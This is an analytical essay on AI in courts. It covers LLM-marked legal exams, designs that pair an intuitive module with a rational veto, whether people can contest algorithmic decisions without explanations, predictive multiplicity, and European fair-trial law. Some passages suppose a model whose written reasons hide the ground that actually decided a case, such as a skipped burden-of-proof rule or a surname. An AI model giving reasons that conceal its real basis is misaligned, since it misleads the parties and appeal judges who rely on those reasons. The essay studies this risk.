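Four language models marked the exams, and no human examiner checked their marks. They ranked the candidates almost identically, but Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the markers could agree and still be wrong, and that they may reward length or a formal tone. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was one of the four markers. Without its own marks it would still have come first, though with a lower score of about 6.8. The exam scores roughly indicate whether a model covers the points that a Brazilian examiner expects, but a judgment could earn all ten points even if its stated reasons played no part in its result.

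### Is it enough to defend the decision afterwards?

Some legal philosophers argue that a decision is justified if someone can defend it with good legal arguments, regardless of how it was reached. On this view, a court may use an opaque system as long as an acceptable justification follows, at least if the system performs no worse than people. These philosophers also want the people affected to receive a simplified description of how the system works.

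The design has two parts. An intuitive module learns from past cases which decisions usually go with which legal problems, and proposes a result. A rational module then works backwards from that result to look for a justification. It uses formal logic that allows for exceptions, so a new fact can defeat an earlier conclusion. If it finds no justification, it can reject the result and have the intuitive module propose another, or the two modules can revise the result step by step.

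Using two modules is better than asking one language model for a decision and reasons, because the second module can reject the first module's proposal. In the debt case, the intuitive module might propose an order against the customer because most such claims succeed. The rational module would search for an argument that she owes the money, find the proof of payment, and block the order.

But the veto is useless where the law allows more than one result. Suppose only one result is defensible in 800 of a court's 1,000 cases, and either side could win the other 200. If a hidden bias in the intuitive module reverses one decision in ten, it affects 80 of the clear cases and 20 of the open ones. A perfect rational module blocks all 80 because no valid argument supports them, but lets all 20 through with sound reasons attached. In sentencing, almost every case is open.

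The design could reduce this problem if the rational module also had to produce an argument for the opposite result. If both arguments succeed, the system would pass the case to a judge. The system would then decide only cases where the law allows only one result, and the court would learn how many of its cases allow more than one.

An appeal court is in much the same position as the rational module. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) consider it essential that the parties can have every step of a judgment examined on appeal. The appeal judges can make several valuable checks. They can compare the stated facts with the file, look up the citations to expose any made-up precedent, and check that the statute was in force at the time of the events. They can also check whether the conclusion follows and whether the judgment answers each side's arguments.

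Checking the written reasons cannot reveal a ground that they omit. Linna and Linna's discussion of the burden of proof suggests an example. When the evidence does not settle whether the customer paid, the law determines which side loses. A model might skip that rule, pick the likelier story and write that the court is convinced she did not pay. The appeal judges could still find the evidence too thin for that conclusion, but they could not tell from the judgment that the model never applied the rule. If the letterhead or her surname decided the outcome, the problem would be even harder to detect, because every sentence in the judgment might be correct. To find such a cause, somebody has to run the file through the model again with the suspected fact changed.

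### Judges' reasons can be incomplete too

Human judges also leave influences on their decisions out of their written reasons. The war crimes experiment by Spamann and Klöhn was in effect a hint test on 32 US federal judges. The defendant's traits swayed the judges' decisions, while the precedent apparently did not. Yet their written reasons did not mention the traits and concentrated on the precedent and other legal and policy arguments. Each judge decided only once, so the experiment cannot show which judges the traits influenced.

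Courts require written reasons both to inform the parties and to improve the decisions themselves. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that writing them is supposed to make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law, although many judicial decisions come with few reasons or none. A judge who finds, while writing up a decision, that the argument fails can still change the decision, which is the human version of the veto. INACIA's instruction to give reasons before the overall label has a similar purpose, but Pereira and colleagues did not compare its results with and without that instruction.

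A language model is easier to test than a judge, even if a judge's mind is just as opaque. If the court has kept the exact version of the model and allows access to it, a tester can change the surname on a file and rerun the case a thousand times in an afternoon, whereas a judge cannot forget a case and decide it again. Testing is also more important for a model, because an unspoken bias would affect every court that uses it rather than a single courtroom, and each of the judgments might survive an appeal.

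## Can a decision be contested without an explanation?

The customer with the €1,900 bill can contest the order without knowing how the software reached it, because her bank statement shows that she paid. The man in the burglary case has no such document, and no way to prove that his risk score of 55 per cent should have been 30. Some lawyers and philosophers argue that contesting a decision always requires an explanation, but this applies much better to his case than to hers.

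### The argument that an explanation is necessary

The argument has three premises:

1. To contest a decision is to show that it contains an error.
2. To show an error, a person must know the grounds of the decision.
3. Only an explanation reveals those grounds.

If all three are true, nobody can contest a decision without an explanation.

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of a fair procedure. According to Metikoš and Van Domselaar, Kaminski and Urban consider contesting without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor". Huang and Grote report that Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest, because people need an explanation to contest a decision. Sarra (2020) writes in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that a person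 who cannot learn the specific reasons for a decision has a "mere faculty to complain".

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest defence in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is a set of abilities to have a say in the rules, plan one's conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She argues that because people cannot avoid institutions such as courts, those institutions are legitimate only if people have these abilities. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, has none of them. He cannot obey rules he does not know, or answer a charge when nobody will tell him what it is.

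Vredenburgh argues that evidence that something went wrong is not enough if people need an explanation to recognise it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him without explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency responsible. Most applicants don't have a father with that expertise, and Vredenburgh argues that they would not have realised from the same evidence that anything was wrong without knowing why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

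Behm contested the rejections without an explanation, so his case does not prove that one is necessary. It suggests that explanations matter most to people who have no expert help. A free lawyer might have helped the other applicants as much as an explanation would have.

Vredenburgh also means something different by "explanation" from what the argument seems to require. To hold decision-makers to account, people usually need to know the rule and the reasons for applying it, not what happened inside the system in their case. This is close to a general explanation combined with written reasons. "Grounds" in the argument can mean either the legal basis of a decision or its cause, and Vredenburgh's defence mainly supports a right to know the legal basis.

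### What a person needs to start a review

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that an explanation can serve. Justification concerns whether an institution should use the system at all. Recourse helps a person get a better decision in future, and contesting aims to change a decision already made. A parole tool might advise a prisoner that finishing a training course would lower his score. This is recourse, and it assumes that his present score is right. Recourse can't help the customer, because it could only recommend that she pay, and she already has.

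They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which here includes having it reviewed or corrected, or having the procedure run again. They deliberately write "information" rather than "explanation". If a system reports that it was very unsure about a case, that gives a reason to look at the case again without explaining the result. The useful information may also concern something outside the system, such as an outdated record.

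How much information a person needs to contest a decision depends on what the information is for. Huang and Grote's triggering standard requires it to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, while the overturn standard requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard for contesting, so a person can contest a decision before showing that it contains an error. The defects in the Dutch OxRec met only the triggering standard, because they were a good reason to recalculate anyone's score but not to change it without checking.

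In Huang and Grote's account, the person affected has to find the error, whereas developers and authorities have to show that the system is reliable in general. The institution may have an interest in hiding its errors, so the person cannot count on its help. Huang and Grote limit their account to fully automated decisions. If a judge used the system as a decision aid, the person would also have to find out how the judge used its output.

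However, the burden of proof can lie with the other side. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating an appeal as a structured exchange of arguments. The institution may begin by asserting its decision without giving reasons, and the person may deny that it is right, also without giving reasons. The institution must then support its decision or lose. This is only a proposal, but in Estonia an objection without reasons already stops a payment order. If the case then goes on to ordinary proceedings, the creditor has to support the claim, without anyone having to explain the software.

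Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, on matters from hiring and credit to criminal justice. Of these, 120 had ended. In 109 of the 120, the challengers had obtained evidence about the system, such as its outputs or comparable cases, and 101 of those challenges succeeded. Only one of the other 11 succeeded, through public outcry and political pressure. Where challengers had evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. The success rate was 94 per cent both when the organisation had given a detailed explanation and when it had given none. All four challenges with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

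These figures do not show that challengers win because they get access to evidence. Stewart classified all the cases alone and warns that strong cases may be more likely both to get access and to succeed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. This rule makes the problem worse, because people who can make specific claims already have a better case. "Full access" could also include the system's logic, which is itself a kind of explanation. The study therefore gives more support to the view that an explanation alone is not enough than to the view that people can contest a decision without one.

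### Why a good track record is no answer

A record of 999 correct orders out of 1,000 helps justify using the court's software, but the customer is not disputing its general accuracy.

Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a medical model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model is 95 per cent accurate, and its reasoning is plausible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can accept that the model is 95 per cent accurate and still have good reason to think it is wrong about him.

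Such a reason can be strong evidence that an order is wrong. Suppose the court's software issues a million orders, and 1,000 are wrong because the debtor had already paid. Of those 1,000 debtors, 900 can produce a bank statement showing the payment. Of the 999,000 people who owe the money, about 100, or one in 10,000, produce an equally convincing statement through forgery or a mix-up. An order against a debtor with such a statement is therefore about 90 per cent likely to be wrong, even though the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

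The track record counts for more when a debtor claims to have paid but offers no evidence. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 debtors who had paid say so, and that one in ten of the others falsely says the same. Fewer than one in 100 of the people who say they have paid are then telling the truth. A court could reasonably refuse to cancel an order when the debtor offers only a denial, but it should still check whether the debtor paid if that takes only a few minutes.

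The customer already knows the fact that decides her case, so she does not need to learn anything from the software. Yaojun, however, can use his diagnosis only if he learns that the prediction depended on his diet. He could learn this from a counterfactual explanation showing that his rating would have been lower if he were not vegan, but such explanations often leave out the fact a person needs.

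### Human judges are opaque too

The legal philosophers who proposed combining an intuitive module with a rational one argue that human minds are more opaque than software. Engineers know how a learning algorithm works in general, even if they cannot say why it produced a particular result, while psychologists are still trying to find out how people make decisions, which are largely unconscious. On this view, people accept a judge's decision without knowing what happened in the judge's head because they are used to explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions.

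Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whose argument Metikoš and Van Domselaar discuss, call it a double standard to demand more transparency from software than from people. Judges' written reasons can leave out what influenced them, yet the parties still argue about those reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think an approximate explanation of a system's output is enough for the same kind of argument.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of what caused an output. It does not justify giving the customer an order without reasons in a disputed case, because a judge would normally have to give reasons. Equal treatment would require software to give whatever reasons a judge would have to give in the same kind of case. Those might be very brief for an undisputed debt and extensive for a prison sentence.

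There is also a case for asking more of software than of judges. A fault in a widely used system affects many people at once, and Metikoš and Van Domselaar argue that this makes effective contesting more important. Stewart adds that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. That difference matters less in court, because the losing party generally cannot question the judge about how they reached the decision.

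Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Even if this is true, a person may be unable to contest a particular score without an explanation.

### Judging the result on its merits

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would assess an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, even if no human judgment lay behind them. His *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) argues that courts should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions and is secure against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports that he finds it hard to see why anyone should prefer judges who demonstrably produce worse work.

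This proposal still gives the losing party reasons, because the opinions consist of them, and she could attack them as she would a human judge's. Someone who receives only a number or an order has nothing comparable to attack. Volokh's test measures persuasiveness, however, and a persuasive opinion can be wrong. The language models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested could argue soundly for either side of the same case, and a panel that saw only one answer might well have accepted it.

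If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that correlations in legal texts cannot support a valid judicial decision, people could use that argument to contest any decision by a system that relies on such correlations, even without an explanation of the decision. But the argument would not help the customer prove that she owes nothing.

Judging a decision by its result alone works badly where the law allows more than one outcome, as in sentencing. A burglar sentenced to 18 months when 12 would also have been lawful can contest the sentence only by attacking the reasons for it, so somebody has to give him those reasons.

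### A rehearing from scratch

A rehearing from scratch is the clearest counterexample to the argument that contesting a decision requires an explanation. A judge decides the case again and gives the first decision no weight. The person contesting the first decision does not have to show an error in it, so nobody has to explain it.

This works only if the new judge starts again. Sarra describes a reviewer who sees the machine's decision and can either confirm it or explain to the organisation why a usually efficient system failed this time. Sarra expects such reviewers to confirm the decision, so the new judge should not see the first result. In the burglary case, the judge should not see the risk score either, or the man will face the same unexplained number again. Sarra also argues that a reviewer who only checks whether the system worked properly, without a real exchange with the person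 affected, has not dealt with the dispute.

Rehearings use up some of the time that the software saves. In the earlier example, a court's software decides 20,000 small claims a year and gets about 1,200 wrong. If half of the people harmed by these errors ask for a rehearing, as do 5 per cent of those who rightly lost, judges have to rehear 600 + 940 = 1,540 cases. At two hours each, this takes 3,080 hours, compared with 40,000 hours if judges decided every claim themselves. If half of the people who rightly lost also asked, there would be 10,000 rehearings, which would take 20,000 hours and use up half of the time saved. A fee would discourage weak requests, but it would also deter poor people with strong ones.

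Even if every rehearing reached the right result, 600 wrong decisions would stand because nobody requested a rehearing. Some of the people who lost these cases might not know that they had grounds to contest the decision. The customer knows that she paid, but someone who lost because the software misread a contract may assume that the court was right. An explanation could reveal the mistake to that person, who might otherwise never request a rehearing.

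Some appeals do not allow a rehearing, because the higher court considers only errors of law and accepts the first court's findings of fact. Suppose a debtor says the claim is too old to enforce. The software may have applied the wrong time limit, which is an error of law. Or it may have found that she acknowledged the debt last year, which in many legal systems restarts the time limit and is a question of fact. The order looks the same in both cases, so without reasons she cannot tell whether she has a ground of appeal. Vredenburgh notes that UK common law recognises this as a justification for requiring reasons. Written reasons would be enough here, because if they state the wrong time limit, the higher court can correct that error whether or not it caused the result.

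A rehearing may also correct one case and leave the fault in place for everyone else. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) value contesting partly because it can reveal systemic errors. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government system that sent people debt notices for supposedly overpaid welfare benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other six. The system would assume she earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she claimed benefits.

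A seasonal worker could use her payslips to get her own notice cancelled without any explanation of the decision, but the next seasonal worker would receive the same kind of notice. A published description of the method would let all seasonal workers see the mistake. A court can find some of these mistakes through rehearings if it records why each result changed and looks for patterns. Even then, it would learn only about faults that affected people who asked for a rehearing.

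### What contesting is for

Whether a rehearing can adequately replace an explanation depends on why people should be able to contest decisions. Metikoš and Van Domselaar compare several theories of procedural justice, and each leads to a different kind of explanation.

Utilitarians mainly want to correct errors at a reasonable cost. The American legal scholar Richard Posner held that legal procedures should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and the procedure itself. Suppose that explanations cost €30 for each of 20,000 claims, or €600,000 a year, and lead to the correction of 300 errors. The explanations cost twice as much as they save if an average error costs society €1,000, but are well worth providing if it costs €5,000. On this view, people with small claims may get no explanation, and an explanation that does not reflect how the decision was actually made is of little use.

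The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people have a right to a correct judgment, so someone with the law on her side should win even if society as a whole loses by it. He did not think people were entitled to the most accurate procedure possible, and thought that how much to spend on preventing errors should be decided democratically. According to Metikoš and Van Domselaar, this theory favours specific and faithful explanations, because each person must be able to find the error in her own case. It would rule out a system that was easier to explain but made substantially more mistakes.

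Other theories, known as dignitarian, value contesting a decision even when it cannot change the result, because they hold that a court must treat people as rational agents who can respond to reasons. For this purpose, an explanation of a specific decision may only need to be plausible, since the parties can debate it as they would debate a judge's stated reasons. But a court could then give a man a plausible explanation for a score that really depended on his ethnicity. He could debate that explanation without being able to challenge the use of his ethnicity, which is what harmed him.

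Relational theories concern how officials treat people, including whether they listen, so an explanation must make sense to the particular person receiving it. Metikoš and Van Domselaar point out that someone worried about her benefits gains nothing from hearing how a neural network processes pieces of text. She might be more reassured to hear that somebody had checked the system for errors.

Metikoš and Van Domselaar prefer the relational approach, but add that explanations must be specific and faithful. Otherwise people may feel heard by the court while its errors continue. This requirement is most convincing for the man with the risk score. If the judge relies on the score, the man has to contest the number itself, which he cannot do effectively if the explanation lists the wrong factors. The customer would get a correct result and a fair hearing from a judge who read her bank statement,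 so explaining the software's mistake would mainly help later customers.

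## What evidence can overturn an individual decision?

It is not obvious what evidence the man in the burglary case could use to challenge a risk score of 55 per cent. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations of a model's output are the wrong kind of evidence, and propose three kinds that should lead to a reversal.

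To test their ideas on the man's case, suppose the court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50 per cent and considers nothing else.

### Three meanings of a correct decision

Let y be the hidden fact that the court would like to know: y = 1 if the man would reoffend after release, and y = 0 if he would not. A decision of 1 means detention and 0 means release. The threshold τ is 50 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish three decisions:

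- The decision that matches the hidden fact, which they call normatively correct: d* = y.
- The decision that the man's features warrant, which they call epistemically correct: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for his true features, such as his age and convictions, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features would reoffend.
- The decision that the court actually makes: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ stands for his features as the court recorded them, and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability.

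Even if the model is perfect, the decision that a person's features warrant may not match what that person would do. Of 100 people with a true risk of reoffending of 55 per cent, 45 would not reoffend. A court that detains all 100 therefore detains 45 people who would not reoffend, although their features warrant detention. The court's actual decision can also differ from the one the features warrant, because either the record or the model's estimate is wrong.

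From these definitions come four levels of contestability. The table runs from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the hidden fact | A decisive fact that the model never received |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true features do not warrant the decision | Wrong feature values, or equally good models that disagree |
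| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong in some similar case | A counterfactual or Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong in some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

If the record is accurate, a decision that is epistemically contestable can also be contested at the two levels below. The top level is separate because a decision can be wrong about the hidden fact even when the record and the model contain no errors.

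All four levels measure a decision against the decision-maker's own aim and threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people settle most disputes about algorithmic decisions by negotiation, and an institution can hardly reject its own standards.

### Why explanations point near the case and not at it

A counterfactual explanation describes a case very similar to the person's that would get the opposite decision. For example, a man who was refused release might learn that the court would have released him if he were 25. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of his file, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sign of each weight shows whether a feature raises or lowers the score for people like him. An anchor is a short rule that fits his file, such as "under 25 with an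 earlier burglary". Nearly all the altered copies that also fit the rule get the same decision he did.

People could compare these explanations with common sense. They may expect very similar people to get the same decision, more convictions to raise the score, or certain facts to be enough for release. An explanation that conflicts with these expectations suggests that the model has made a mistake. But Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even if the expectation is right, the mistake may be in someone else's case.

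They show this with an artificial model in which each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true risk equals x. The model's estimate is 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise, so in the upper half it falls as the true risk rises. A defendant with x = 0.70 gets an estimate of 60 per cent, so the court detains him. A counterfactual shows that someone with x = 0.76 would get 48 per cent and go free, even though that person is more dangerous. LIME gives x a negative weight, even though the true risk rises with x. Both explanations show that the model is bad, but the defendant's true risk is 70 per cent, so the court's rule still requires his detention, and the wrong decision is the other person's release.

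A decision tree that they trained on German credit data behaved just as oddly. It rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. This does not show that the rejection was wrong, since the mistake could have been to accept the larger request. (The tree was right in 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.)

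A conflict of this kind can still be a good reason for a review, because if two people should get the same decision and do not, one of the decisions must be wrong. However, the intuition that similar people should get the same decision often fails near a threshold. Someone with a risk of 51 per cent may be very similar to someone with a risk of 49 per cent, but a threshold between those values is meant to separate them.

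The argument is weakest for Anchors. If certain facts are always enough for release and they apply to the man, then his own detention is wrong, not just a decision about someone similar. The paper's counterexample avoids this only because the person in it does not meet the rule's conditions. The man would not need an Anchor to show this, because the rule already contradicts his detention. Few rules about human behaviour are that reliable, but many legal rules are. If a statute forbids detention before trial for his offence, he must go free whatever his score.

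### What counterfactuals reveal and what they miss

Counterfactuals work better when a person complains that a decision depended on something the law forbids. If changing only the man's ethnicity would lower his score from 55 to 48 per cent, he has a strong ground for contesting his detention. Huang and Grote would let him use this counterfactual even if a smaller change to another feature would also have freed him, and even if ethnicity was not the main reason for the score.

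Discrimination does not fit any of the four levels, because a model can use ethnicity and still estimate the risk correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise it as a reason to contest a decision, but set it aside to concentrate on factual errors. A court must still consider it, because relying on a forbidden feature may make a decision unlawful regardless of what the man would have done after release.

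Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true of the same decision. The authority could tell the man that he would have gone free with one fewer conviction, and not mention his ethnicity. Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection. Advice meant for recourse would not help him either, because it concerns things he can change, which excludes most forbidden features.

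A full check soon requires many tests, because forbidden features can affect a decision in combination. Changing only the man's ethnicity or only his sex might make no difference, while changing both reverses the decision. With k forbidden features and one alternative for each, there are 2^k − 1 combinations, which is seven for three features and 1,023 for ten. Features that stand in for forbidden ones, such as an address, add more combinations.

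Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that it would have accepted a debt-to-income ratio below a certain limit, she could discover the mistake, provided she knew that her ratio was already below that limit. A counterfactual about any other feature would not reveal the mistake. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be easier and safer.

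Calculation errors can be even harder to notice. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that the Dutch OxRec software used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems when predicting general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571. A drug problem still raised the score, as expected, so neither a counterfactual nor a LIME explanation would have looked suspicious.

### Equally good models that disagree

Some of the choices developers make when they build a model are arbitrary, such as the starting point for random numbers. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different results. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, named this predictive multiplicity and found that such models made highly conflicting predictions on reoffending data. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity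 in Probabilistic Classification*, extended the idea to probabilities by measuring the range of scores that competing models give one person.

Suppose that the court's developers train 100 equally accurate models. Their scores for the man run from 41 to 63 per cent, with 62 models above the threshold and 38 below it. If his features warrant detention, the 38 are wrong about him, and if they warrant release, the 62 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 38 per cent chance of being wrong. In general:

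probability that the decision is epistemically wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares (models for detention, models for release)

The formula assumes that the man's record is accurate and that the court has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others. Even then, it only measures the doubt. The smaller share can never exceed one half, and in this example most of the models agree with the court's. Freiesleben and colleagues include such disagreement among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal, but on its own it is a better reason to start a review than to reverse a decision. Agreement among all 100 models would not prove that the score was right either, since they could all contain the same error.

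To use this evidence, the man needs to know how many models fall on each side, the range of their scores and how the developers selected them. Freiesleben and colleagues want a random selection of plausible, accurate models, made without regard to the person's features. Otherwise the developers could keep only models whose results match the court's decision. The selection should also be large, because a small one tends to understate how evenly the models are split. If the possible models were split equally, the smaller side would average about 38 per cent of a random sample of ten, instead of 50.

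Similarly accurate models may disagree about only a minority of people. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied data from RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 similarly accurate models to predict who would return to prison for a new crime committed within five years of release, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models gave quite different weights to the same features, yet nearly 70 per cent of people got the same prediction from all 78. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91 per cent of the time.

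Most of the disagreement was about people close to the threshold, as the man with 55 per cent would be. Other studies have found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest this is partly because all 78 of their models had to meet extra conditions, such as similar error rates across groups. Their models are therefore not the random selection that the formula requires.

They propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, because they think doubt should favour the defendant. They compare this to a "built-in appeal", since the person benefits without having to object. Under this rule the man would go free, even though most of the models' scores count against him. He would go free because of a decision about who should bear the doubt, and that decision cannot be derived from the probabilities alone.

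Under this rule, the court misses more people who reoffend. Compared with single models of the same type, the rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. It would still flag far more people than the present RisCanvi model, which wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-reoffenders and missed 84 per cent of reoffenders. The outcome also depends on how many models the developers train, since one low score is enough to avoid a flag and a larger set is more likely to contain one.

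### A conviction that belongs to someone else

Suppose the court's record lists two earlier convictions for the man, but one of them belongs to another man with the same name. In a logistic regression model, his recorded features might add up to s = 0.2, which gives the score of 55 per cent. If each conviction adds 0.4 to the sum, removing the wrong one lowers the sum to −0.2 and the score to 45 per cent, so the court should release him under its own rule.

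Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a correction makes the decision epistemically contestable if the model always decides correctly when its data are correct. No real model meets this condition, but a court that rejected the new score for this reason would be questioning the model on which it had based the man's detention. A wrong entry is therefore the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, provided that correcting it moves the score across the threshold. If the man's score had been 70 per cent, removing the conviction would have lowered it to 61 per cent and the decision would not have changed.

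The court should correct the record before it compares models. All 100 models in the example scored the man as having two convictions when he has one, so their 62 to 38 split can't be used to judge his risk. With the correct record, perhaps only nine would still put his risk above 50 per cent.

The man needs a list of the values the court entered about him and a way to rerun the model with the correct ones. An explanation is a poor substitute for the list because it may not include convictions.

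### A limited number of questions

Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which lets a person choose a limited set of relevant inputs and see the model's score for each. Huang and Grote propose something similar so that people can test their own suspicions instead of relying on whichever counterfactual the authority selects. With five queries, the man might correct the conviction, then change his ethnicity, then his address, then both, and save the fifth.

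Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries because someone with unlimited queries might be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People might also learn to manipulate their own data, which would mainly help those who are already privileged. But with few queries, each poor choice matters, and the man may not know which parts of his life are relevant. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge to help people decide what to ask. People could test the most plausible suspicion first, or spread the queries across different kinds of features.

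Stewart also wants to let people test a system by changing its inputs, without seeing how it works inside and before they have to file a lawsuit. Where the risks are high, licensed representatives would do the testing for them. In a criminal case, the defence lawyer and an expert could do this. The reasons for limiting queries largely disappear if the formula is public, as OxRec's is, because anyone can calculate as many variations as they like.

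### A fact the model never received

Now suppose that both convictions are the man's own and that 55 per cent is the right score for his features. Since his arrest, a road accident has left him unable to walk. The model has no input for this, so no correction or query would bring it into the score. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. If e stands for the new fact, the features alone warrant detention, but the features and the new fact together warrant release:

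d(x) = 1, but d(x, e) = 0

They base this on the principle of total evidence, that people should form beliefs using all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that perfect predictions from more features lead, on average, to no more wrong decisions than perfect predictions from fewer. As stated, the proof works only for a threshold of 50 per cent.

More evidence helps a court, but it doesn't always reduce the number of errors. Suppose a court detains defendants whose risk of reoffending is above 20 per cent, and ten of 100 defendants would reoffend. If the court knows nothing else, it releases everyone and is wrong about ten of them. New evidence then shows that 40 of the defendants have a risk of 25 per cent and the other 60 have none. The court detains the 40 and is wrong about 30 of them. But a threshold of 20 per cent implies that a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful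 detention. If each wrongful detention counts as one unit of harm, the total harm falls from 40 to 30.

Nobody is likely to have data on burglars who recently lost the use of their legs, so the man has to persuade a judge that his risk is now below 50 per cent. That should be easy with this injury. If the new fact were instead a place in a drug treatment programme, the judge would have to guess whether it lowers the risk to 52 per cent or to 35.

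The man therefore needs a list of the features the model uses, so he can see what it leaves out. He also needs a chance to submit new evidence, and a judge with the power to depart from the score.

Supplying a missing fact can also hurt a defendant. The Dutch probation service's version of OxRec treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, because staff had no way to enter one. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, people with such an illness therefore got scores that were too low. A prosecutor could use that omission to challenge a low score, as a defence lawyer could use the injury.

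### Questions of fact and open legal standards

The framework fits the debt case even better than the custody case, because the customer's bank statement can show that the order does not match the facts. The man in the custody case can only show that his estimated probability of reoffending should be lower, since nobody can yet observe whether he would reoffend.

This approach fits badly where a court has to apply an open standard such as reasonableness, because the parties have no hidden fact y to uncover. If y were defined as the decision an appeal court would reach, a person could prove only that the system had predicted the judges badly. Disagreement between models also need not indicate an error here, because the different sentences they produce may all be lawful.

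Even where the court predicts a fact, a lawyer would challenge much that the framework takes for granted. The man could argue that the law does not allow detention for a 50 per cent risk, or that a score covering two years is irrelevant when his trial is four months away. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can challenge an institution's aims and thresholds, but do not analyse such challenges. Correcting the score to 45 per cent would also not free him if the judge used it only as a decision aid and would have detained him anyway because he has no fixed address.

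The framework also assumes that the person and the institution both want a correct decision, and leaves open who should supply the evidence when their interests conflict, as they often do in criminal cases. Unless the law requires someone to tell him, the man cannot find out that a file he has never seen contains a namesake's conviction, or that 38 other models would have released him.

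## What do EU law and the European Convention require?

In Europe, a treaty and two EU laws could require someone to show the man in custody his record and explain his score. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial in 46 countries, whatever technology their courts use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision. The AI Act adds a similar right for people affected by a decision aid, but probably nobody can use it against a court yet.

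### The right to a fair trial

Article 6 of the Convention requires a court to give reasons for its judgment and to hold adversarial proceedings. Metikoš and Van Domselaar explain that the second duty obliges the court to disclose all relevant documents it holds. They cite two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, *H. v. Belgium* (1987) and *Ruiz-Mateos v. Spain* (1993). (Detention before trial comes under Article 5, which gives the detained person a similar chance to answer the case against him.)

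If the judge receives a report with a risk score, the defence should therefore receive it too. A defendant who reads in it that he has two convictions can object that one belongs to someone with the same name. But a court that pays for a commercial system usually has only the output, not the formula. If the system is a neural network, there may be no document that explains why the score is 55 per cent.

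The duty to give reasons leaves a similar gap. Judges must justify their decisions, but it is unclear whether they must also justify a score they rely on. At the end of 2025, Metikoš and Van Domselaar knew of no case law on how Article 6 applies to courts' own use of AI. The Strasbourg court could treat a score like an expert's report, which the parties may challenge even if they cannot follow all of the expert's reasoning. Or it could decide that parties cannot properly answer evidence whose basis nobody can examine.

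### Opaque systems and effective remedies

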